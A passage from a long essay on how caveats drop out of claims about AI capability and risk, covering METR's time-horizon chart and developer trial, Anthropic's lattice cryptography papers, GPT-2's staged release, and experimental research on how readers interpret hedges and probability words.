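Some critics think the chart's own flaws are a bigger problem than how people read it. The New York Times article quotes the researcher Nathan Witkin, who called METR's evaluation "a hair's breadth from being totally useless". *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 advanced through horizons of one to four hours, and that only 14 of the tasks fell in that range. A company that happened to train its model on similar problems could raise its result a lot by solving a few of them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that no model had succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which most resembles ordinary work.

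METR had acknowledged much of this. It reported in its paper that models did worse on messier tasks, and the list's author agrees that the number of tasks, about 170 in the original paper, "is now becoming a problem". The dispute is over which results still hold. He stands by the long-run trend of one doubling every six or seven months, and by the extrapolation that AI would reach tasks that take a person one working month, or 167 hours, in about 2030, but not by the exact time horizon of any one model.

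The slope can be sound even when the individual points aren't, because the chart covers such a wide range. He gives the example of GPT-2, from early 2019, whose horizon might be 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. A crude calculation using only GPT-2 and Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 5.4 months with the lower value and 6.5 months with the higher one. A sixfold uncertainty about the starting point changes the estimated doubling time by about a fifth.

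*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this more thoroughly by allowing for errors in the human times. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The slope of the trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because it would then underestimate how long those tasks take most experts. The published data can't show whether it did.

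In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while longer ones became steadily harder. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time doesn't have to mean steady progress, because if horizons keep doubling at the same rate past 30 minutes, models must be improving faster than before.

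The evidence for the recent acceleration is weaker than the evidence for the long trend. The list includes a warning from its author's colleague that most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times. If METR's estimates of those times are systematically too long or too short, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

### Limits are not a sign of slow progress

Despite the chart's limits, later measurements indicate that AI is improving rapidly and that the chart did not exaggerate the pace. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. They found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the original trend of doubling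 every seven months would have raised it to about seven hours by November 2026. The tasks have changed, so the comparison is rough, but the original trend was clearly too slow. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, and by early March she already considered that much too low. Most forecasters in Todd's scoring also underestimated recent progress.

Coverage of the November report dropped limits in ways that both overstated and understated AI progress. The headline of Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, omits the 50% success rate and the restriction to software and similar tasks. It also rounds up, since 27 hours is about 70% of a working week by METR's convention. Yet the article understates the acceleration by giving the original chart's doubling time as roughly four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon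 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) makes the same mistake. The paper's main figure was seven months. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 131 days, or 4.3 months, but only for models since 2023. A reader of either article would think the pace had barely changed, when it had nearly doubled.

The report's results on judgment are also easy to misread. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Faisal summarises these results by saying that no model "cleared the bar". But models are getting better at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

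Tests on real work give similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at a success rate of 80%, horizons extrapolated from models' benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as Google's.

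Naam's comparison is good evidence against treating the chart as a measure of ordinary work. It is weaker evidence for his title's claim that the chart is wrong, because METR had warned that its tasks were cleaner than most jobs and that horizons vary enormously between kinds of work. AI can also still be improving at real work even if the gap is large. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them, up from 23% in March.

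Some limits can't reach the public at all. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers. METR disclosed this and said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside readers know how uncertain METR is, but they can't weigh the evidence for themselves. They can still report the conclusion accurately. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) kept both METR's range for the speed-up and its view that AI probably caused most of it. Newsroom America added a hedge but credited AI with the whole increase, writing that AI "might be accelerating AI progress" at Anthropic by a factor of two.

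### The trial that "proved" AI slows programmers

METR also produced the favourite statistic of people who doubt that AI helps programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, well-established open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI allowed. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

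The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But they took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the trial showed a slowdown but left its size uncertain. The gap between belief and result is arguably the more useful finding, because many claims about AI and productivity rest on asking people how much time they saved.

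The title carries three limits: the date, the developers' experience and the kind of project. The researchers also listed four things for which the trial gave no evidence:

- that AI fails to speed up many or most software developers;
- that it fails to speed up people in other kinds of work;
- that future systems won't speed up developers in the same setting;
- that nobody could use the existing systems more effectively in that setting.

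Sceptics nevertheless took the trial as proof that the AI coding revolution was mostly hype, according to The Star. In this case, leaving out the limits made AI look weaker. The trial was a demanding test for AI because experienced developers were working on projects they knew well. They already had the background knowledge that an AI system lacks, and their projects had high standards for new code. A newcomer to the same project might have gained a lot from using AI. The trial is compatible with the time-horizon chart because METR's benchmark tasks need little background knowledge and a program can score them.

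METR began repeating the experiment in late 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because the tasks on which AI helped most were the most likely to be missing. Many developers had become unwilling to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the trial.

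The New York Times article reports this as a speedup that was "probably" about 20%. It keeps the hedge and uses the returning developers' result, but omits that newly recruited developers showed a much smaller speedup and that both groups' intervals include zero. Quoting only "19% slower" in 2026 was less accurate than this, but quoting only "20% faster" also leaves out the uncertainty. METR has also turned to methods that don't require anyone to work without AI, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

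### Lattices and "encryption-breaking" AI

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four cryptography papers with results that one of its internal models had found. The papers concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the point nearest to a given position, appear to be hard even for quantum computers, so cryptographers have built new encryption and signature systems on them. One paper describes an attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems.

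The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems on structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, and each part of that description is a limit. The algorithm needs a quantum computer. It applies only to certain problems on lattices with extra algebraic structure, which designers add to keep keys small and calculations fast. "Quasi-polynomial" describes how the work grows as the problem gets larger, and a problem of a given size may still be far out of reach. For example, for a problem of size n = 1,000, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰¹ steps, while one that takes n to the power of log₂ n needs about 10³⁰. That is an enormous theoretical improvement, but still impractical. These formulas are only illustrations, not the ones in Anthropic's paper.

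The phrase "encryption-breaking" omits all of these limits and the three reassuring papers. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, put the phrase in quotation marks in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the lattice-based US standards for exchanging keys and signing data. On 3 December, NIST, the agency that sets those standards, said it remained confident in them.

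The summary "not a threat" also leaves out important qualifiers. The panel expects the attack to improve, and it describes its assessment as initial in the title. It advised organisations to continue moving to cryptography that resists quantum computers. Anyone who heard only that the result was harmless would also miss that an AI model had found a substantial new attack on a problem that experts had studied for years.

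In the same week, news broke that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use and had told the US government about them without publishing the details. US officials urged a faster switch to newer systems but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these discoveries are separate from the lattice papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

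The published work on lattices and the undisclosed weaknesses are easy to confuse, since both involve AI, Anthropic and encryption. But NIST's statement and the panel's assessment concern only the lattice work, so they offer no reassurance about the undisclosed weaknesses. Outside cryptographers can check the lattice proofs, whereas the public has only the word of officials and companies for the other findings. The denial of an "immediate and widespread" threat also leaves room for one that is immediate but limited, or widespread but some way off. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings.

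The opposite confusion could do more damage. Someone who believes AI has broken both the old systems and their lattice-based replacements may see no point in switching, though experts advise it in both cases.

### GPT-2 and "too dangerous to release"

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. The company published a paper and a much smaller version of the model but held back the full one, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

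The announcement expressed concern about misuse, but the description of the model as too dangerous to release came from the coverage. The *Guardian*'s headline said that the system "may be too dangerous to release, say creators", which keeps a hedge but attributes the description to OpenAI. *Wired*'s headline called it "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". Neither headline conveyed that the decision was provisional or that a smaller version was already public.

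OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019, and the full model in November. It reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also reported that people found the full model's text only slightly more convincing than the previous version's, and that outside researchers had shown how extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

The short version of the story, that OpenAI once said GPT-2 was too dangerous to release and the world survived, has become a standard joke about AI warnings. The joke began almost at once. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, remarked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies.

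The joke is partly fair. GPT-2 was feeble by later standards, the delay brought OpenAI a great deal of publicity, and the company never said how likely misuse was or how much of it would justify holding the model back. A warning that vague is hard to prove wrong, so critics had little to test except the headline. But OpenAI had said that misuse was possible and that a delay would give people time to study it. People who make the joke are rebutting a prediction of disaster that the company hadn't made. An immediate release probably wouldn't have gone very differently, but the lack of visible misuse after a gradual one doesn't prove that. It is even weaker evidence about later models. GPT-2's horizon on METR's chart is a few seconds at most, and models with horizons of more than a day raise different questions about what people could do with them.

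## How do readers respond to a hedged warning?

Writers often leave out qualifiers because they expect readers to find them dull, confusing or a sign of weakness. In most experiments these effects are small. A bigger problem is that readers often understand a qualifier differently from the writer, so a hedge can be repeated word for word and still not convey what the writer meant.

### Attention and understanding

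In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) showed 164 people short news stories adapted from real press releases. Some stories ended with a general caveat about the need for more research, some also gave a specific reason for caution, and some had no caveat. Half the participants rated how confident the researchers seemed, from 0 to 100, and the other half rated how interesting the story was.

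The general caveat made the researchers seem about 14 points less confident, and the specific one about 19. Psychologists often express such differences as d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. A d of 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large, and these differences were 0.9 and 1.2. Ratings of interest changed by less than half a point. Another 99 people found the stories just as easy to understand with a caveat as without one.

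Interest ratings might be too crude to show a small loss. To check, Bott and colleagues compared press releases on appealing and dull topics. The topic had a clear effect on interest (d = 0.54), but the caveat had almost none (d = 0.02). In the same study's experiment with trainee journalists, described earlier, the trainees gave 323 reasons about releases with a caveat, and only 17 of these mentioned the caveat or the need for more research.

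A caveat can make researchers seem less confident even if readers don't understand it. One story, about testosterone and empathy, gave as a "caveat" the fact that the hormone had also made part of the brain more active, which isn't a limitation. Nonsense caveats like this lowered the researchers' apparent confidence by about 6 points. The same information had no such effect when the story introduced it as exciting or interesting. Bott and colleagues conclude that writers should include a caveat even if many readers won't follow it. But their result also means that a critic could make a well-supported warning seem less certain by attaching an irrelevant limitation.

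The participants were paid to read each story to the end, so these experiments can't show whether a caveat makes people stop reading or decide not to share a story. Some evidence suggests that caveats discourage sharing. For *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (2024), Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues used Pei and Jurgens' model to score the certainty of more than 2 million tweets about research. Among tweets by the same user, those one standard deviation more uncertain received about 4% fewer retweets.

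In a follow-up experiment, 292 people read tweets that ChatGPT had rewritten to sound either certain or uncertain. They were less willing to share the uncertain versions (d = 0.22) and expected their followers to find them less interesting (d = 0.21). One of the confident versions said a study "unequivocally demonstrates" an effect where the original tweet had said "may", so the experiment measured the benefit of exaggerating as well as the penalty for hedging. If the effect holds more widely, people can end up seeing fewer qualifiers even when nobody deletes any, because people share confident messages slightly more often.

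### Trust

Admitting uncertainty can increase trust. In an experiment reported in *Simplifying Science* (Jensen, 2007), 910 students read news articles about cancer research that contained different amounts of uncertainty. Some articles attributed the doubts to the scientists who had done the research, and others to outside scientists. Readers trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when the article contained more uncertainty and attributed it to the scientists who had done the research. *Including limitations in news coverage of cancer research*, by Jensen, Carcioppolo and colleagues, reports a later experiment with 1,082 people, in which hedged articles also left readers less fatalistic about cancer.

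Readers also respond differently to different kinds of uncertainty. In a 2020 review of experiments on science communication, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that error ranges and probabilities had either positive effects or none, while disagreement among experts often had negative effects. A journalist who replaces a researcher's error range with a quotation from a critic keeps the story uncertain, but in a way that is more likely to reduce trust.

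*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared stating uncertainty in numbers with stating it in words, in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first experiment, one group read that the United Kingdom had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third was told, without a range, that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table pools the four online experiments and gives each effect as d, relative to stating no uncertainty.

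| Outcome | Numerical range | Vague statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a real article about unemployment on the BBC News website answered questions. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly more uncertain, but had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

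People should rely less on a rough estimate than on an exact one, so lower trust in a number isn't always a harm. The range also differed from the vague statement in content, not just in using numbers instead of words. It showed that the unemployment figure was unlikely to be off by more than about 5%, while the vague statement set no limit, so readers could reasonably have imagined a larger error.

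Halving or doubling the width of the range made no clear difference to how uncertain the number seemed. Readers apparently noticed that there was a range but, without context, couldn't tell whether it was wide. If that holds for AI forecasts, readers might react to Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% much as they would to a range of 4% to 6%. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't make the number seem more uncertain, so readers may miss that hedge even when a journalist keeps it.

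These figures described the present or the past, but the best-known numbers about AI risk are forecasts. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* of the research says that "Numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine", without limiting the claim to present or past figures. Some evidence suggests that it also holds for forecasts. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,519 people in several countries about Covid-19 statistics. A numerical range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source, and a follow-up study found similar results for current and future figures. But people can soon compare a forecast of Covid cases with what happened, which they can't do with a forecast of extinction.

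### The same words, different probabilities

The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, officially defines its probability words. "Very likely" means a chance above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) asked 223 people to read sentences from an IPCC report and give their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability its authors had in mind.

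Only 3% of readers who hadn't seen the definitions gave a range for "very likely" that stayed above 90%. Among those who could look up the definitions at any time by clicking a button, only 6% did. The test was strict, since a range of 85% to 99% counted as only partly consistent with the definition. But about half of each group gave a range for "very unlikely" that lay entirely above 10%. The wording of the sentences may have caused some of these errors. One said it was "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", a double negative that the researchers created by editing the original.

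*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later study that found the same pattern in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 responses. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Some of this is unavoidable, because someone who misjudges a probability near zero can hardly guess too low. Printing the numerical range beside the words made people's estimates more similar across languages and brought them closer to the official meanings.

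If readers treat AI forecasts the same way, they may assume the chance of catastrophe is well above 5% when a writer uses "very unlikely" to mean 5%. They may also assume it is well below 95% when a writer uses "very likely" to mean 95%.

Other common phrases are vaguer still. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes an online quiz that more than 5,000 people took. Their probability estimates varied most for "realistic possibility", even though British officials define it as a 40% to 50% chance. They split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" suggests a higher probability. They chose to take the quiz, so they may not represent the wider public, but a more typical group would be unlikely to agree with each other much more.

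### What "can" means to speakers and listeners

A speaker may choose "can" because an outcome is extreme, while the listener takes it to mean that the outcome is probable. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, gave people information about laptop batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. They tended to say that a battery "will" last 1.5 or 2.5 hours, but that it "can" last 3.5, the maximum. In another experiment, people took statements with "can" to describe probable outcomes.

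*People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) describes a study in which people saw a set of possible rises in sea level. They called a rise of 45 cm "possible" when it made up 10% of the cases, and the same people later estimated its chance at 50%.

In those earlier studies, the researchers chose the word and asked participants to supply the number. When Juanchich and colleagues let people choose both, they usually predicted the most common outcome and predicted an extreme one only about 15% of the time. They still overestimated how likely their predictions were. The preference for extremes therefore seems specific to certain words, such as "can" and "possible", rather than common to all predictions.

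Those words are common in warnings about AI. A careful researcher may write that AI "could" cause human extinction because she can't rule out the worst case, and a reader may conclude that she considers it fairly likely. The misunderstanding may be smaller with "could" than with "can", the word Teigen and Filkuková tested, because "could" sounds more tentative. But a newspaper won't prevent it by quoting her exactly. In further experiments, Juanchich and colleagues found that people considered predictions of the most common outcome more useful but predictions of extreme outcomes more interesting, which gives an editor a reason to choose the worst case for a headline.

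### Warnings of extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a common criticism of extinction warnings, that they distract people from the harms AI already causes. In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's potential to cause catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

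This is strong evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. It doesn't show whether extinction warnings take newspaper space or lawmakers' time away from present harms, since space and time are limited in a way that concern may not be. In the University of Zurich's article about the study, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. She leaves out that qualifier in her social media post, which is quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. The writer who quotes it concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

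Concern doesn't necessarily lead to action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages centred on extinction haven't produced sustained public engagement, and that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. A headline may still briefly raise someone's concern about extinction without giving them anything to do about it.

A longer and more forceful presentation may have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. Of the attendees who had known little about the topic, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described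 experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Attendees also became more confident in their answers.

The survey had no comparison group, and people who choose to attend such a talk may be unusually open to its argument. Nate Soares, one of the survey's two authors, also co-wrote the book. The questions concerned the risk from "unimpeded AI development", but the abstract gives the 70% as the probability of existential risk "from advanced AI". Anyone who quotes only that sentence leaves out the condition that nobody intervenes.

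No published experiment seems to have given one group a hedged warning about AI catastrophe and another group the same warning without its hedges. Until someone does this, researchers have to infer the effect of the hedges from studies on other topics.

### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Some people worry that if warnings about AI are exaggerated, nobody will listen when the danger is real. The best evidence comes from weather warnings, where false alarms are frequent and researchers can count them.

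*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. This fits the cry-wolf argument, although areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect casualties.

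Surveys have produced a different result. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The false-alarm rate in a person's county didn't predict whether they said they would take shelter, and people had little idea what the rate was. People may act differently when a siren sounds than they say they would in a survey, so this result doesn't refute the casualty figures.

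In a laboratory task in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants used advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. They followed the advice less when it produced more false alarms, but slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. A cry-wolf effect therefore seems real but modest. At least in this task, people followed the advice more and made better decisions when it also stated the uncertainty as a probability of frost.

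Dropping a qualifier can make a sound forecast look like a false alarm. Suppose an expert gives a 5% chance of catastrophe by a certain date, a sceptic gives 0.1%, and a reader thinks each equally likely to be right. If the date passes safely, the reader should still think it about 49% likely that the expert was right, because she had given that outcome a 95% chance and the sceptic 99.9%. But if a headline had misled the reader into thinking the expert was 95% sure of catastrophe, the same calculation would give only about 5%.

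Someone who read about "exactly how long is left" for humanity in the *Daily Mirror* may make this mistake about *AI 2027*. People can see that some tornado warnings are right, but nobody would be left to see that an extinction warning was. The public record of extinction warnings will therefore contain only apparent false alarms, whatever the true risk. Warnings about smaller AI disasters can build a more useful record.

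### When hedging makes a risk easy to ignore

Too much hedging can also be dangerous, because readers may treat it as permission to do nothing. A 20% chance of disaster is serious, but it counts as "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, and that word draws attention to the disaster not happening. "There is a small chance" can describe the same probability while drawing attention to how the disaster might happen.

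*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compares these two kinds of wording in eight experiments with 4,150 people. Participants thought there was less scientific consensus behind predictions that used negative words such as "unlikely". A reader may therefore think that scientists disagree about the risk, when they agree that it is small. In the University of Essex's press release, *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025), Juanchich warns that calling a serious outcome "unlikely" may make people less willing to support preparations for it. The press release's headline goes further than the paper's title, from the communication of climate science to public trust in science as a whole.

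This is compatible with the finding that people overestimate the probability behind "very unlikely", because a reader can give a word too high a number and still take it as advice not to worry. For example, she might put "unlikely" at 35% and still conclude that it is sensible to wait. An experiment that collects only percentages would miss this, as would a comparison of texts that checks only whether a hedge is still there.

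The opposite mistake is to remove hedges so that people will take a risk seriously. That may work once, but it creates the apparent false alarms described above. It also hides the information a government needs to decide how much a precaution is worth. A 5% chance of losing everything can justify a large effort without being exaggerated to 50%.

### From cancer news to catastrophe

Most of these experiments concerned health findings, unemployment or the weather. Readers will probably misread "can" and "very unlikely" in warnings about AI too, because these are ordinary words and the misreadings have appeared across many subjects. Caveats will probably also make AI researchers sound less confident, as they did the researchers in Bott's stories.

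The reassuring results on trust are harder to extend to warnings about AI. A range of 3.7% to 4.1% for unemployment suggests a careful measurement, while a range of 1% to 40% for catastrophe may suggest that the expert doesn't know. Readers might respect her honesty or stop listening, and the existing experiments can't show which. The lower fatalism that Jensen and colleagues found may not appear either. Many readers can respond to cancer news by changing what they eat or asking a doctor, but they have little control over the risk of an AI catastrophe, because reducing it depends mostly on governments and companies.

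Probabilities may also matter less to readers when the outcome is terrible. Juanchich and colleagues mention probability neglect, a tendency to focus on how bad an emotionally charged risk would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. If extinction has this effect, readers may respond to a 1% chance much as they would to a 10% chance, and removing the number would change their feelings less than the other experiments suggest. Removing it would still matter to an official comparing that risk with others, because a tenfold difference in probability makes a tenfold difference in expected loss.

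## How can AI risk and capability claims be worded so that their limits survive?

People who write about AI risk disagree about how to word warnings. Some want to state every probability and condition, while others want to keep probabilities of extinction out of policy. Some prefer to explain their arguments slowly where there is room for detail, while others would rather announce a blunt conclusion to everyone. Nobody seems to have tested these approaches against one another, so most of the evidence comes from what happened when people tried them.

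### Numbers with their conditions

Carlsmith preferred numbers to vague phrases. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, also argues that probabilities are useful for unique or rare events, including in policy. She works for Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and can later see who was right. A summary posted under her piece adds that forecasts create accountability by showing who consistently predicts AI progress well.

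The main weakness of this approach is that the numbers often don't reach readers, or mean different things to different readers. Only a quarter of the retellings in Graeber's experiment kept the speaker's confidence figure. Even when a figure reaches the public intact, as Lina Khan's did, people can take it as either reassurance or alarm. Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, note that this is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call techno-optimistic.

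### No headline probability of extinction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not base policy on such numbers at all. An estimate can rest on past cases, as in car insurance, or on a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no such theory, so forecasters can rely only on their own judgement.

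Those judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

A good track record can't settle who is right, because ordinary forecasting contests barely penalize people for overestimating rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never goes below 1%. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Even so, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. These figures assume that the contest covers events of every probability, so that very few are rare. A contest made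 up only of rare events would need far fewer forecasts, but its results still might not apply to forecasts of extinction. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, similarly argues that data on deaths caused by today's AI would reveal little about the future technology people fear.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't ask forecasters to stop publishing, but to explain clearly the evidence and method behind each forecast. They think surveys that report only combined numbers should carry no weight. Carlsmith's report comes closer to their standard than a survey median does, because it sets out separate premises and reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of milestones, such as test scores or economic effects, because events can prove them wrong. For example, everyone can now see that AI researchers' forecast about famous open problems in mathematics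 was very bad.

One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can conclude that restricting AI development is likely to increase it. They reply, in a footnote on a related point, that people who want to limit others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't make a low estimate any better founded than a high one. Removing the numbers also leaves writers with words such as "possible" and "unlikely", which readers interpret even more loosely.

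Another reader pointed out that a forecast of catastrophe depends on how hard people will try to prevent it, a problem that better wording could partly solve. Suppose a forecaster gives a low number because she expects governments to act. If a government does nothing because the number is low, her assumption fails. A forecaster can leave human action out of an asteroid forecast but not an AI forecast, because people build AI, and companies make it more controllable simply to sell a better product. To give a useful probability, she therefore has to state what she assumes about safety work and regulation. The AI Futures Project's rule that its forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown removes at least one ambiguity.

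### Channels that keep the detail

Some people would rather choose their audience than compress their argument. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, many of whom work on AI risk. Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, explained why the Centre had become wary of mass media. He compared spreading ideas to the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line, and asked four questions about any channel:

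- How many ideas can it cover?
- How much detail can it include about each one?
- Are people there likely to change their minds?
- Can the speaker find out what people misunderstood and adjust the message?

A heated political argument on Twitter does badly on all four, while a long conversation does well. Vaughan's main example was "earning to give", the idea that some people can do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating much of their pay. A philosopher had explained the argument and its complications in a 15-page paper. After he and others presented a simpler version in the media, one headline read "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The Centre shifted its focus to books, podcasts, conferences and local groups.

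This strategy can control only what its followers publish. In *Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*, a campaigner who has advised politicians on social media accepts most of Vaughan's model but argues that staying off social media leaves a gap for others to fill. People then meet an "almost you", a version of the idea put together by someone who half remembers it, and may never look for the original. AI research has the same problem, since METR's time-horizon chart would have spread on social media whether or not METR posted there.

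The Centre for Effective Altruism later changed course. Its chief executive wrote in *Stewardship* (2025) that the movement had under-invested in telling its own story and had "let critics define us". The new approach has not yet had a proper test. The Centre's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that its outward communications had "not yet translated into impactful outcomes" after a year, but its communications team had only three people instead of the planned seven. The Centre's reputation is also a poor measure of the fidelity model, because much of the damage to that reputation came from the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors.

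Repeating a claim accurately matters more when a garbled version could do more harm. Someone who hears a simplified case for giving to charity may still give sensibly. But if a company hears a garbled warning that AI has already broken the replacements for today's encryption, it could decide not to upgrade.

### Blunt conclusions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a hedge misleads when the writer isn't in doubt. Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI gave three reasons for speaking bluntly. The first is that many people at other organisations agree with MIRI in private but say something milder in public, so few people are making the full case. The second is that audiences can tell when someone is trying to manage their reactions.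 The third is that governments won't take drastic measures unless officials understand that MIRI thinks everyone will otherwise die.

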